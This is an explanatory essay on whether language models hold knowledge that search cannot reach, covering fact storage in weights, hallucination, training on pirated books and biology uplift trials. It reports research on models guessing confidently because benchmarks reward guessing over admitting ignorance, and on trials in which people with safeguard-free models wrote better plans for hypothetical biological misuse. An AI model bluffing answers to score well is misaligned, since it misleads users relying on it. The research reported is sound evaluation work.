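The science fiction writer Ted Chiang popularised this idea in a February 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. He began with a photocopier at a German construction company that printed the same area for three rooms of different sizes. The three area labels looked similar, so the machine had saved memory by storing one and reusing it for all three rooms. The copies were legible, so nothing looked wrong. Chiang argued that ChatGPT keeps an approximation of the web, as a JPEG keeps an approximation of a photograph, and fills the gaps with something plausible. On this view, the facts it makes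 up are compression errors, like the wrong room sizes.

He ended by asking how useful a blurry copy is to people who still have the original, which is similar to LeCun's objection about Google.

### How much the weights hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models can store by training them on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and the biographies varied in wording. Because the facts were random, the researchers knew how many bits of information they contained and could calculate from a model's accuracy how many it must have stored. With enough training, models of many sizes and designs levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter. Models can use facts stored this way to answer questions, such as when a person was born, as well as to recite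 the biography.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could get better at predicting them only by memorising them. The researchers then measured how many fewer bits it took to encode the strings with the trained model than without it. As they added training data, this saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

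Allen-Zhu and Li's figure counts usable facts, while Morris and colleagues' figure counts everything a model can memorise, whether or not a question can elicit it. Both figures depend on the experimental set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels. The models Morris and colleagues trained on random strings had at most about 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a trillion-parameter model means extrapolating by a factor of about 50,000.

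With that caution, consider a model with a trillion parameters and a training text of 20 trillion tokens, or word fragments, at about four bytes each:

| | Size |
|---|---|
| Training text | 80 terabytes |
| The same text at Chinchilla's rate for Wikipedia (8.3%) | 6.6 terabytes |
| The weights on disk, at two bytes each | 2 terabytes |
| Memorised content, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 450 gigabytes |
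| Factual knowledge, at 2 bits per parameter | 250 gigabytes |

The training text is 320 times larger than the store of facts. Even after excellent compression, it is about 15 times larger than everything the model could memorise, so the model must lose most of the wording. Morris and colleagues saw this in small models trained on web text without duplicates. With enough text, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. Real training data contains duplicates, which helps explain why models can still recite widely quoted passages.

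However, facts take up much less room than the sentences that express them. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biographies runs to more than 300 characters, but its facts can be stored in about 47 bits, or 6 bytes. That is enough to pick out one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. At that rate, 250 gigabytes would hold these details, without names, for about 40 billion people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. A large model should therefore have room for many obscure facts, if it can learn them in training.

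### Which facts survive

Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter only after training on each fact about 1,000 times. After 100 exposures, they stored about half as much. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models given 100 exposures stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they would have without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored less than models trained without junk did after 100. Marking the useful text, as if every Wikipedia paragraph began with the site's address, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

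A language model loses information less evenly than a JPEG, which discards fine detail across the whole picture. A model can store the opening of a famous speech word for word but nothing about the mayor of a small town.

By 2023, researchers had seen the same pattern in models trained on ordinary text. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions much better if many training documents covered the answer, and that larger models did better on rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that models were unreliable on less popular subjects, and that giving them retrieved documents helped in those cases.

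Li (2026) updated this work in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 models with published sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, or nearly 5 points per doubling. Li also cites evidence that larger models learn facts more effectively in training, so size may help partly because a larger model can learn a fact from fewer examples.

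At the sixth level, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still answered 67 per cent of questions correctly. At the seventh, the best models answered only 22 to 28 per cent correctly, and Li attributes some of those correct answers to lucky guesses. Questions at this level include naming the specialism and one piece of work of a computer scientist whose papers have only 10 to 50 citations. Li assigned questions to levels partly by which models could answer them, so some of the decline comes from the test's design.

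Newer models can recall more obscure details, though. Li and his colleagues had been asking new models for years about Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly said that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest.

Scores on broader tests have moved the same way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave models 6,000 specialist questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, without search or other tools. One question asks for the energy content of a particular kind of coke to one decimal place. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models answered 39 per cent correctly. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, later recorded 67 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1.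 In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 again has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) consists of 1,000 short factual questions, also for models without tools. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on it rose from 54.5 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro. The company also reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35 per cent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on another test, whose answers all appear in Wikipedia according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). Those facts were very probably in both models' training data, so the remaining errors are mostly failures to store or recall them.

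Li found almost no improvement over time among open models of the same size. The gains at the frontier are compatible with that, because the newest models may be larger, better at recalling what they have stored, or both. Their developers do not publish their sizes.

### Why models make up answers

If a model always flagged the gaps in its knowledge, they would do little harm to a user with a search engine, who could look up the missing facts. A false answer is worse because the user may not realise they need to search.

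*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces false answers to both training and testing. Many facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, and some appear only once in the training text. A model trained to predict text will still produce a date where a date belongs. Kalai and colleagues showed that, after this initial training, the error rate on patternless facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appeared only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

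Developers could train a model to say when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. The AA-Omniscience benchmark subtracts a point for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average score from guessing is p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 50 per cent.

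Models differ greatly in how often they guess. On the original AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the rest, or about half of the whole test. On the revised version, the published scores imply that Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 per cent right and 22 per cent wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 per cent right and only about 5 per cent wrong.

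When Claude Fable 5.1 answers a question from this test instead of declining, it is therefore wrong about one time in four, compared with about one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. The farmer's questions are mostly easier than these. But if she asked something equally obscure and could look it up afterwards, she might be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it stores fewer facts.

How often a model declines to answer also depends on its instructions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its results page *SimpleQA Verified* that without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. When Epoch AI added an instruction not to abstain, the average rate among the models it retested fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent.

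The added instruction changed how often the models answered at the risk of being wrong, without changing their weights. This is hard to reconcile with Chiang's account of false answers as compression artefacts. Lossy storage explains why a model lacks a fact, but whether the model then makes one up depends largely on how its developers trained it and what its users ask for.

### What a degraded copy would not contain

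A language model can sometimes learn facts that none of its training documents states, which a lossy copy of those documents shouldn't be able to do. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave a model extra training on the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a number. Afterwards, without any distances in its prompt, the model could name the city as Paris and answer questions about it. Other models, trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, could state its definition. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complicated patterns.

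*In-Cell Learning* reports that a model could combine two facts that researchers had written into its weights in separate sentences to answer a question that no sentence in the training text answered. It did so about twice as often as it combined facts from its original training, which suggests that models miss many of the connections they could make.

Chiang's supporters could reply that lossy decompression always produces something that was not in the file, as when software fills in missing detail in a photograph. But the software creates that detail by blending what surrounds it, and blending distances cannot produce the name of a city.

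Mathematics offers stronger evidence against the compression view. Gemini has produced apparently new solutions to Erdős problems, and GPT-5 linked Zhivotovskiy's unpublished theorem to multi-objective optimisation. A lossy copy of published papers would not contain those solutions or that link.

These results mean that we cannot measure the value of a model's stored knowledge only by how much of the training text the model retains. None of them shows that this knowledge is accurate or complete.

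### Compression by finding rules

A better defence of the compression view is that the best way to compress regular information is to find the rule behind it. The invented biographies include the city where each person works, which is always the city of the employer's headquarters. Storing the city separately for 20 million people would take about 160 million bits, at 8 bits each. Storing it once for each of the 263 employers would take about 2,100 bits. A model that stores the city by employer can also give the right city for an employee who never appeared in its training text.

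Researchers have long connected compression with intelligence for this reason. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea from Shannon, through a 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test, to the Hutter Prize of 2006, which rewards better compression of Wikipedia. It also cites evidence that the better a language model compresses text, the better it tends to do on other tasks.

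Morris and colleagues found that small models memorised their training text while it fitted within their capacity, and got little better at predicting new text. Once the text exceeded that capacity, the models started to generalise, and their predictions of new text improved. The researchers suggest this may happen because a full model has to share information between examples, and the examples have general patterns in common.

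Chiang accepted part of this. He wrote that the most efficient way to compress a large collection of sums would be to work out the principles of arithmetic, but pointed out that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, failed at sums with large numbers. This criticism was fair for GPT-3 but does not apply to models that can solve problems Erdős left open.

Arbitrary facts are different, because no rule will produce them. Li's example is the year an institution was founded. A model might narrow it down to about 500 plausible years, but it still needs about 9 bits to store the right one, whatever its design. The number of parameters needed for a given level of performance on reasoning tests has halved about every three and a half months. If factual recall had improved at that rate, scores on Li's test would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of a fixed size. Li measured a rise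 of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This partly answers Chiang's question about the use of a blurry copy. The farmer should look up this year's licence fee, because it is arbitrary, changes often and appears on a page that a search can find. Her question about the pipe depends on the relation between width, flow and friction, a regularity that thousands of pages illustrate. A model that has learned this relation can apply it to her pipe, which no page describes. With only the original web pages, she would have to find the rule in their examples and work out her own case.

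### Knowledge that works in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found another weakness that the compression view does little to predict, which is that language models can often recall a relationship between two people from one person's name but not from the other's. If a database records that one person is another's mother, a user can search for either name. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

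A likely explanation is the way models are trained. Training on a sentence that gives Tom Cruise's name and then his mother's makes her name more probable after his, but does much less to make his name more probable after hers. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the drawbacks of storing knowledge in weights, and adds that such knowledge is hard to extract unless the model saw it in varied forms during training. Common facts usually appear in many forms and in both directions, while a long-tail fact may appear in only one form and one direction.

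Capacity estimates can overstate how much stored knowledge a model can use. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) found that leading models had stored nearly all the tested facts but failed to recall many of them. These facts may have been less obscure than Li's hardest ones.

Li compared 30 models with and without lengthy reasoning before answering. Reasoning improved the score in 18 cases, by as much as 17 points, but the average change was only 2.3 points. The benefit was greatest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure, which suggests that reasoning can help a model recall a fact only if the model has stored it.

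One-way recall is a particular problem for people who need a model to tell them what to search for. Reference works usually go from a name to a description, as in a glossary entry for "penstock", but the farmer has the description and needs the name. For a common term like this one, enough pages probably also go from the description to the name. The Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma is more obscure, but GPT-5 still produced it from Gowers's description of his problem.

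But if a term appears on only a few specialist pages, a model might be able to define it but not name it from a description. Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so supplying the right page would help, but someone would first have to find that page without knowing the term.

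## Books, paywalled papers and other text that search does not surface

A searcher may know which document she needs and still be unable to read it. Suppose the farmer finds websites that cite an old handbook on small water turbines. She can see its title and a library's catalogue entry online, but not its text. A model trained on the handbook may be able to tell her some of what it contains. LeCun's claim that people can get the same information from Google would then be wrong about that book, at least in practice.

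### Four obstacles to reading

Some text appears in search results but costs money to read. Someone who looks up a medical question often finds the abstract of a journal article but has to pay to read the rest. In *The State of OA* (2018), Piwowar, Priem and colleagues estimated that at least 28 per cent of all scholarly articles were free to read, as were 45 per cent of articles published in 2015. Newer articles are more likely to be free, but old ones can still matter, as the 1961 and 1984 papers on Erdős's problems did.

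Other text is online only in fragments. Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books. For many of those still in copyright, it searches the full text but shows only a few lines around a match. The farmer could learn that the handbook discusses pipe friction on page 112 but be unable to read the page.

Many pages are free and complete but hard to find because no search engine has indexed them or they rank below hundreds of others. This group has no fixed size, since a page that ranks 300th for one query may come first for another.

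Finally, web pages disappear. In October 2023, for *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center tried to open nearly a million pages that Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, had saved between 2013 and 2023. A quarter no longer existed, including 38 per cent of those from 2013 and 8 per cent of those from 2023. Usually the website still worked but the page was gone. The true loss is probably greater, because Pew counted only pages that returned a definite error and ignored those whose content had changed. Pew also found that 54 per cent of English Wikipedia pages had at least one dead link in their references.

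### What developers have trained on

Developers rarely publish lists of the books they train on, but lawsuits have made some of this information public. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what the company had collected. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate collections, including 196,640 from Books3 and at least five million from Library Genesis (LibGen). In 2024 it hired a former Google executive to obtain "all the books in the world" by other means. It then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

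Anthropic's engineers picked different subsets of these books to train different models, and the company resisted telling the court which ones. The size of the collection is therefore a poor guide to what any one model has learned.

Thirteen other authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over its Llama models. According to the same court's ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Meta first tried to license books and discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally did not hold the rights to license books for AI training, and only one proposed a price. In spring 2023, after its staff took the question to Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the "shadow library" LibGen instead. It gave up on licences once it confirmed that LibGen contained most of the books that certain publishers could offer. OpenAI has also admitted using books from shadow libraries,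 as Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*.

About two-thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, the web archive that Pew sampled. Models have therefore probably trained on many pages that have since disappeared from the web.

Less is known about paywalled papers, because both lawsuits were about books. Shadow libraries also hold journal articles, and some academic publishers have sold access. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft in May 2024. Where no deal has been disclosed, outsiders have to infer what a model trained on from how it behaves. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O’Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's models recognised passages from 34 books published by O'Reilly Media. GPT-4o scored 82 per cent on paywalled passages,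 where 50 per cent would mean guessing. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was relatively better at recognising the free samples. This suggests that GPT-4o trained on the paywalled text, although the text may have come from pirated copies. The result also needs some caution because one of the researchers founded the publisher.

### The legal position in late 2026

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", which depends partly on the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the authors' books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. He also allowed the company to scan books it had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The company will pay about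 $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The first payments were expected in the week of November 23, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, but with obvious reluctance. He thought the authors' best argument was that models could flood the market with competing books, but they had offered no evidence for it. He wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that his ruling affected only these thirteen authors. They are still suing Meta for allegedly sharing pirated books while downloading them. In October 2026 Chhabria took over three more authors' suits against the company (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard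 author suits against Meta*, 2026).

In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, an AI company that had used summaries written by editors at Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the summaries for a very similar purpose. It is unclear how far the decision applies to language models, because Ross's tool only returned passages from existing court opinions. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues on behalf of copyright owners that the decision should concern language model developers.

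The *New York Times* and other publishers are also suing OpenAI, and at the start of November 2026 a judge had not yet decided whether training on their articles was fair use. The US government has sided with OpenAI. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. The foundation argued that the training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. The publishers say that neither is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

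If courts accepted Wikimedia's view, a developer could train a model on an article that the developer's search tool could not lawfully reproduce. This would make stored knowledge somewhat more valuable relative to search, though perhaps not by much in practice. Copyright protects an author's wording and not the underlying ideas, so a model might still lawfully fetch the article and explain it in other words.

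Even if the developers lose, future models might not be trained on many fewer books. Chhabria pointed out that a company that loses a fair use case often just has to pay for a licence.

### How much of a book a model can use

A model trained on a book may be unable to recite it or even answer questions about it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured recitation in 14 models with downloadable weights, using 200 books from Books3. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, which produced about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

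They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This test is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce all 50 in a row only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. When the researchers gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced an almost perfect copy of the entire book.

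In *Kadrey*, by contrast, expert witnesses could not get any Llama model to produce more than about 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. One reason may be that Meta had trained its models further to stop them reciting, whereas Cooper and colleagues tested versions that only continue a text. The books also differ, since *Harry Potter* is quoted all over the web.

Commercial chatbots can retain long passages too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports these results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

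| Model | Longest nearly exact passage |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9,070 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6,658 words |
| Grok 3 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 821 words |

From Grok 3, the researchers recovered only 1.3 per cent (about 3,700 words) of *A Game of Thrones*, which is also famous but much longer. Even when the models' output differed from a book's wording, it often repeated the book's plot, themes and characters' names.

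Word-for-word recall is least useful to people who can't get hold of a book, because the books that models reproduce best are in almost every public library. But the farmer only needs the model to have learned the handbook's information about turbines, not its exact wording.

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested models on 12,916 books by removing a character's name from a passage and asking the models to fill it in. Models did better on books in Books3, a collection of pirated books, than on books outside it. Popularity could explain some of this gap, because pirates may prefer popular books, which people also discuss widely online. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used differences in how well Books3 covers each publication year. If a book's year affects a model's score only through the book's chance of being in Books3, the differences in scores between years can be used to estimate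 the effect of including a book. This assumption could fail if people also write more online about books from the years that Books3 covers best.

In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag says that the reported gain of 21 to 23 per cent in some models is an artefact of the method and depends on a very narrow definition of performance. He is right that the test is narrow, since a model could fill in a name without understanding anything else about the book. The test still provides useful evidence about obscure books, for which Jia and Nagaraj found a larger effect than for popular ones. A model can learn the characters of a bestseller from reviews and fan sites, but its only source for a forgotten novel may be the book itself.

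The same should apply to an obscure handbook, though a model is more likely to learn a rule with examples in every chapter than a figure that appears once.

### What search reaches and weights do not

Without search, a model has no access to a flood warning issued this morning, the current flow in the farmer's river, or the record of whether her neighbour already has a licence to take water from it. This kind of information often sits in a database that builds a page only when someone fills in a form. A search engine may not have a copy of the record either, but it can lead her to the form.

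Website owners are also closing some pages to AI developers while leaving them open to readers. They usually do this with robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that named crawlers should avoid. An owner can admit a search engine's crawler and refuse one that collects training data, though crawlers can ignore the file. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues found that robots.txt files now fully restricted at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of training text, and at least 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

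In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how much models lose when developers respect websites' opt-out requests. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text with and without the sites that had opted out. Leaving those sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge, presumably because other sites contain the same facts. But performance on biomedical questions fell when they excluded major publishers. Larger models might lose more, because they can store more obscure facts.

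A new restriction doesn't erase what a model has already learned, and older copies of the page may remain in archives such as Common Crawl. But if a site blocks the crawler that fetches pages for an AI assistant, the assistant can't read a page that the farmer can open in her browser. She can paste the text into the conversation only if she already knows that the page exists.

### Libraries and the cost of waiting

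It would be a mistake to treat books and paywalled papers as knowledge that only a model can provide. People have other ways to get nearly all of this text:

| Obstacle | Another way to read it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Library subscription, interlibrary loan or a copy from the author | A visit or a wait |
| Only fragments online | The printed book | A visit, a wait or the price |
| Unindexed or ranked too low | A librarian or a specialist database | Skilled searching |
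| Removed from the web | A web archive | Finding the page's old address |

The court cases support this objection. Meta and Anthropic got millions of books from shadow libraries that anyone can use for free. Chhabria noted that this kind of file-sharing is copyright infringement in the vast majority of cases, which will keep a law-abiding farmer away but is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime. For that person, a model's training on pirated books adds less than the size of the collections suggests. The printed books that Anthropic scanned were also on public sale. The only text strictly exclusive to a model is material that outsiders cannot get at all, such as private data from a developer's users or partners.

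However, access that takes weeks can be too slow to be useful. Suppose the handbook cites a report, which cites a paper, and the farmer needs to follow five such references. If each interlibrary loan takes a week, she will wait five weeks, even if she spends only a few hours on the work. She can't order everything at once, because she learns about each document from the one before. If the model has learned the relevant material, it can answer in seconds. She might not mind the delay if she has all winter to plan, but with a deadline next week she would have to do without the documents.

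The size of this advantage depends on what access people already have. A researcher at a well-funded university can open most paywalled papers immediately, so a model trained on them mainly saves her the time it takes to read them. An independent inventor without a subscription might gain much more. Areas near new patent libraries produced extra patents until people could read patents online. This suggests that the gain from access is real but lasts only until people find an easier way to get the same documents.

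The farmer could also ask the model which book covers her problem, then borrow that book from a library for its exact table of pipe sizes. If the model invents a title, she will probably find the mistake within a minute by checking the library catalogue.

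## Written tasks tested against an internet-only group

To measure uplift, researchers give one group the internet and another group the internet plus a model. Studies of libraries, search engines and early chatbots mostly compare one source of information with another. Many uplift trials are about biology, because developers and governments want to know whether models could help people misuse it. Participants write answers or plans, which nobody carries out.

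In a well-run trial, the researchers assign people to groups at random, so any difference in knowledge between the groups is due to chance. Everyone gets the same tasks and deadline. Experts mark the work without knowing who had a model, so their opinions of AI can't influence the marks. Blinding is imperfect for written work, though. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with models wrote longer responses with more step-by-step lists, and a grader who knew that style could often guess which group a response came from.

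### Small effects in the first trials

One of the earliest trials was the RAND study that LeCun mentioned in his TIME interview. In 2023, 36 people worked in teams on plans for a hypothetical attack, some with only the internet and others with one of two language models as well. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports that average scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and that neither difference was statistically significant. The teams used public versions of the models, which refused some requests. Because people worked in teams, there were also fewer plans to compare than participants, so the study might easily have missed a moderate effect, though it could have detected a dramatic one.

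OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group only the internet and the other half the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five research tasks. An outside expert scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the participant had access to GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores.

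Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were also higher with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Some of the difference in completeness may be due to wordiness, since a model writes down details that a person might find but leave out. People with GPT-4 took about as long as people without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

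This is weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds. With 25 people in each group, a trial will usually detect an effect only if it is so large that the average person with a model beats almost four in five of the people without one. OpenAI also tested many outcomes at once, so it set a stricter threshold for each to avoid mistaking chance for a real effect. If it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been statistically significant. The company argued that the usual standards don't suit this kind of research, because missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. A few people in the GPT-4 group never used it, which would have made any measured effect smaller.

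This trial tests stored knowledge more directly than most later ones because GPT-4 had no browsing tool. Everything it contributed came from its weights, its reasoning and the conversation. The participants were like a farmer with a browser and a closed-book model. Adding the model raised experts' scores by less than one point out of ten. OpenAI also found that participants could locate relevant papers online more easily than it had expected, which fits LeCun's view of the models of the time.

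### Larger gains in 2025

The differences were bigger a year later. Anthropic ran several trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical misuse of biology. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet group and made far fewer critical mistakes.

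These groups were small. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes one such trial with 8 to 10 people in each group, whose work was graded by the consulting firm Deloitte. The institute listed no trials for the other six developers it examined, including OpenAI, whose 2024 trial presumably fell outside the comparison. Anthropic uses its results to justify its own safeguards, so evidence from outside the company is valuable.

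The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible virology protocol with a model as with the internet alone. The ratio doesn't show how many succeeded, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model only repeats what people could have found on Google.

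### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues published a much more detailed trial in February 2026. They tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology tasks. Six sets consisted of questions, and participants had between an hour and a half and six hours for each. The other two involved programming or long design problems, and the longest took up to 13 hours. Participants with access to models could choose among several, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

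One cohort consisted of ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. They answered the questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other cohort consisted of 47 people with technical backgrounds, who did the longer tasks, usually one each, and stayed in one condition. Under the planned allocation, the first cohort would have supplied about 390 of some 450 answers, so the overall result depends heavily on those ten people. Some participants weren't typical beginners because they had experience of testing or prompting language models, and one mentioned past laboratory work.

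Alternating between days with and without the model lets researchers compare each person with themselves, so one very skilled participant can't skew the result. But it isn't random assignment, and people remember what they learn. A concept the model explained on Monday might help with Tuesday's question too, which would shrink the measured gain. People might also try less hard on days without the model, which would inflate the gain.

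Overall, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent with models. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the ends of that interval correspond to an accuracy with models of about 12 and 27 per cent.

The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. These are some of the average scores, as percentages of full marks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
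|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of three programming tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the virology questions, people had to pick out every correct statement from a list. Someone guessing at random would get a list of four completely right one time in 16 (about 6 per cent), and longer lists less often. The internet group's 5.1 per cent is therefore not far from guessing, even though they had up to 90 minutes for each question. People with models were still ahead at every checkpoint when Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, so strict marking doesn't fully explain the gap.

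The participants' notes help explain why search helped so little. One person without a model wrote that the available sources were far too complex to understand. Another had to watch an entire video course to learn what a standard piece of software did. Both had found public information but couldn't use it. A third, who had never seen a particular file format, read the official documentation and was making good progress within an hour, so the internet group could manage when the source was clear.

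People with models used Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web, on only 37.5 per cent of their tasks. One participant described the models as having no current internet access. Stored knowledge and reasoning therefore probably account for a good part of the advantage over the internet-only group, though the researchers didn't report separate scores for tasks done with and without Deep Research.

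### When everyone gets the key paper

On the long virology design task, however, participants with models did no better than the internet-only group. The researchers had given everyone the paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this made it a test of reading rather than of finding literature.

If they are right, much of a model's value lies in getting people to the right information, and it adds little once people have it, which would support the view that models help mainly where search fails. But only about 15 people attempted this task, all from the technical cohort, and their instructions accidentally left out a required part of one answer. People with only the internet also scored 58 per cent, so they had little trouble with the paper, unlike those who struggled to understand their sources. The models that tried the task alone had web access but weren't given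 the paper, and consistently found suitable literature.

The results on the programming tasks were also mixed. People with models did much better on two of the three, but everybody scored zero on the third, so that task couldn't have revealed any benefit.

### Novices, experts and models working alone

Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts without models for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. On virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices scored 27.7 per cent and the experts 22.2. On the fourth, a set of molecular biology questions, the experts scored 32.5 per cent and the novices 25.3.

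The comparison disadvantaged the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask colleagues, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. Many specialists would score higher with three times as long. Even so, the internet group showed that people who had studied film or English could not normally approach a virologist's score by spending an extra hour on Google.

Novices often did worse than the models they were using. Models working alone scored 49.2 per cent on the molecular biology questions, almost twice the score of novices with models. On another set of practical research questions, the models scored 60.5 per cent and the novices 42.2 per cent. A novice could have done better by copying a good model's answer, but needed to know which model to copy. About half of those with models expressed doubts about which one to trust, and 83 per cent reported checking a model's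 output at least once. Although checking normally makes sense, a beginner who compares a correct answer with a confusing web page may well abandon the answer. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

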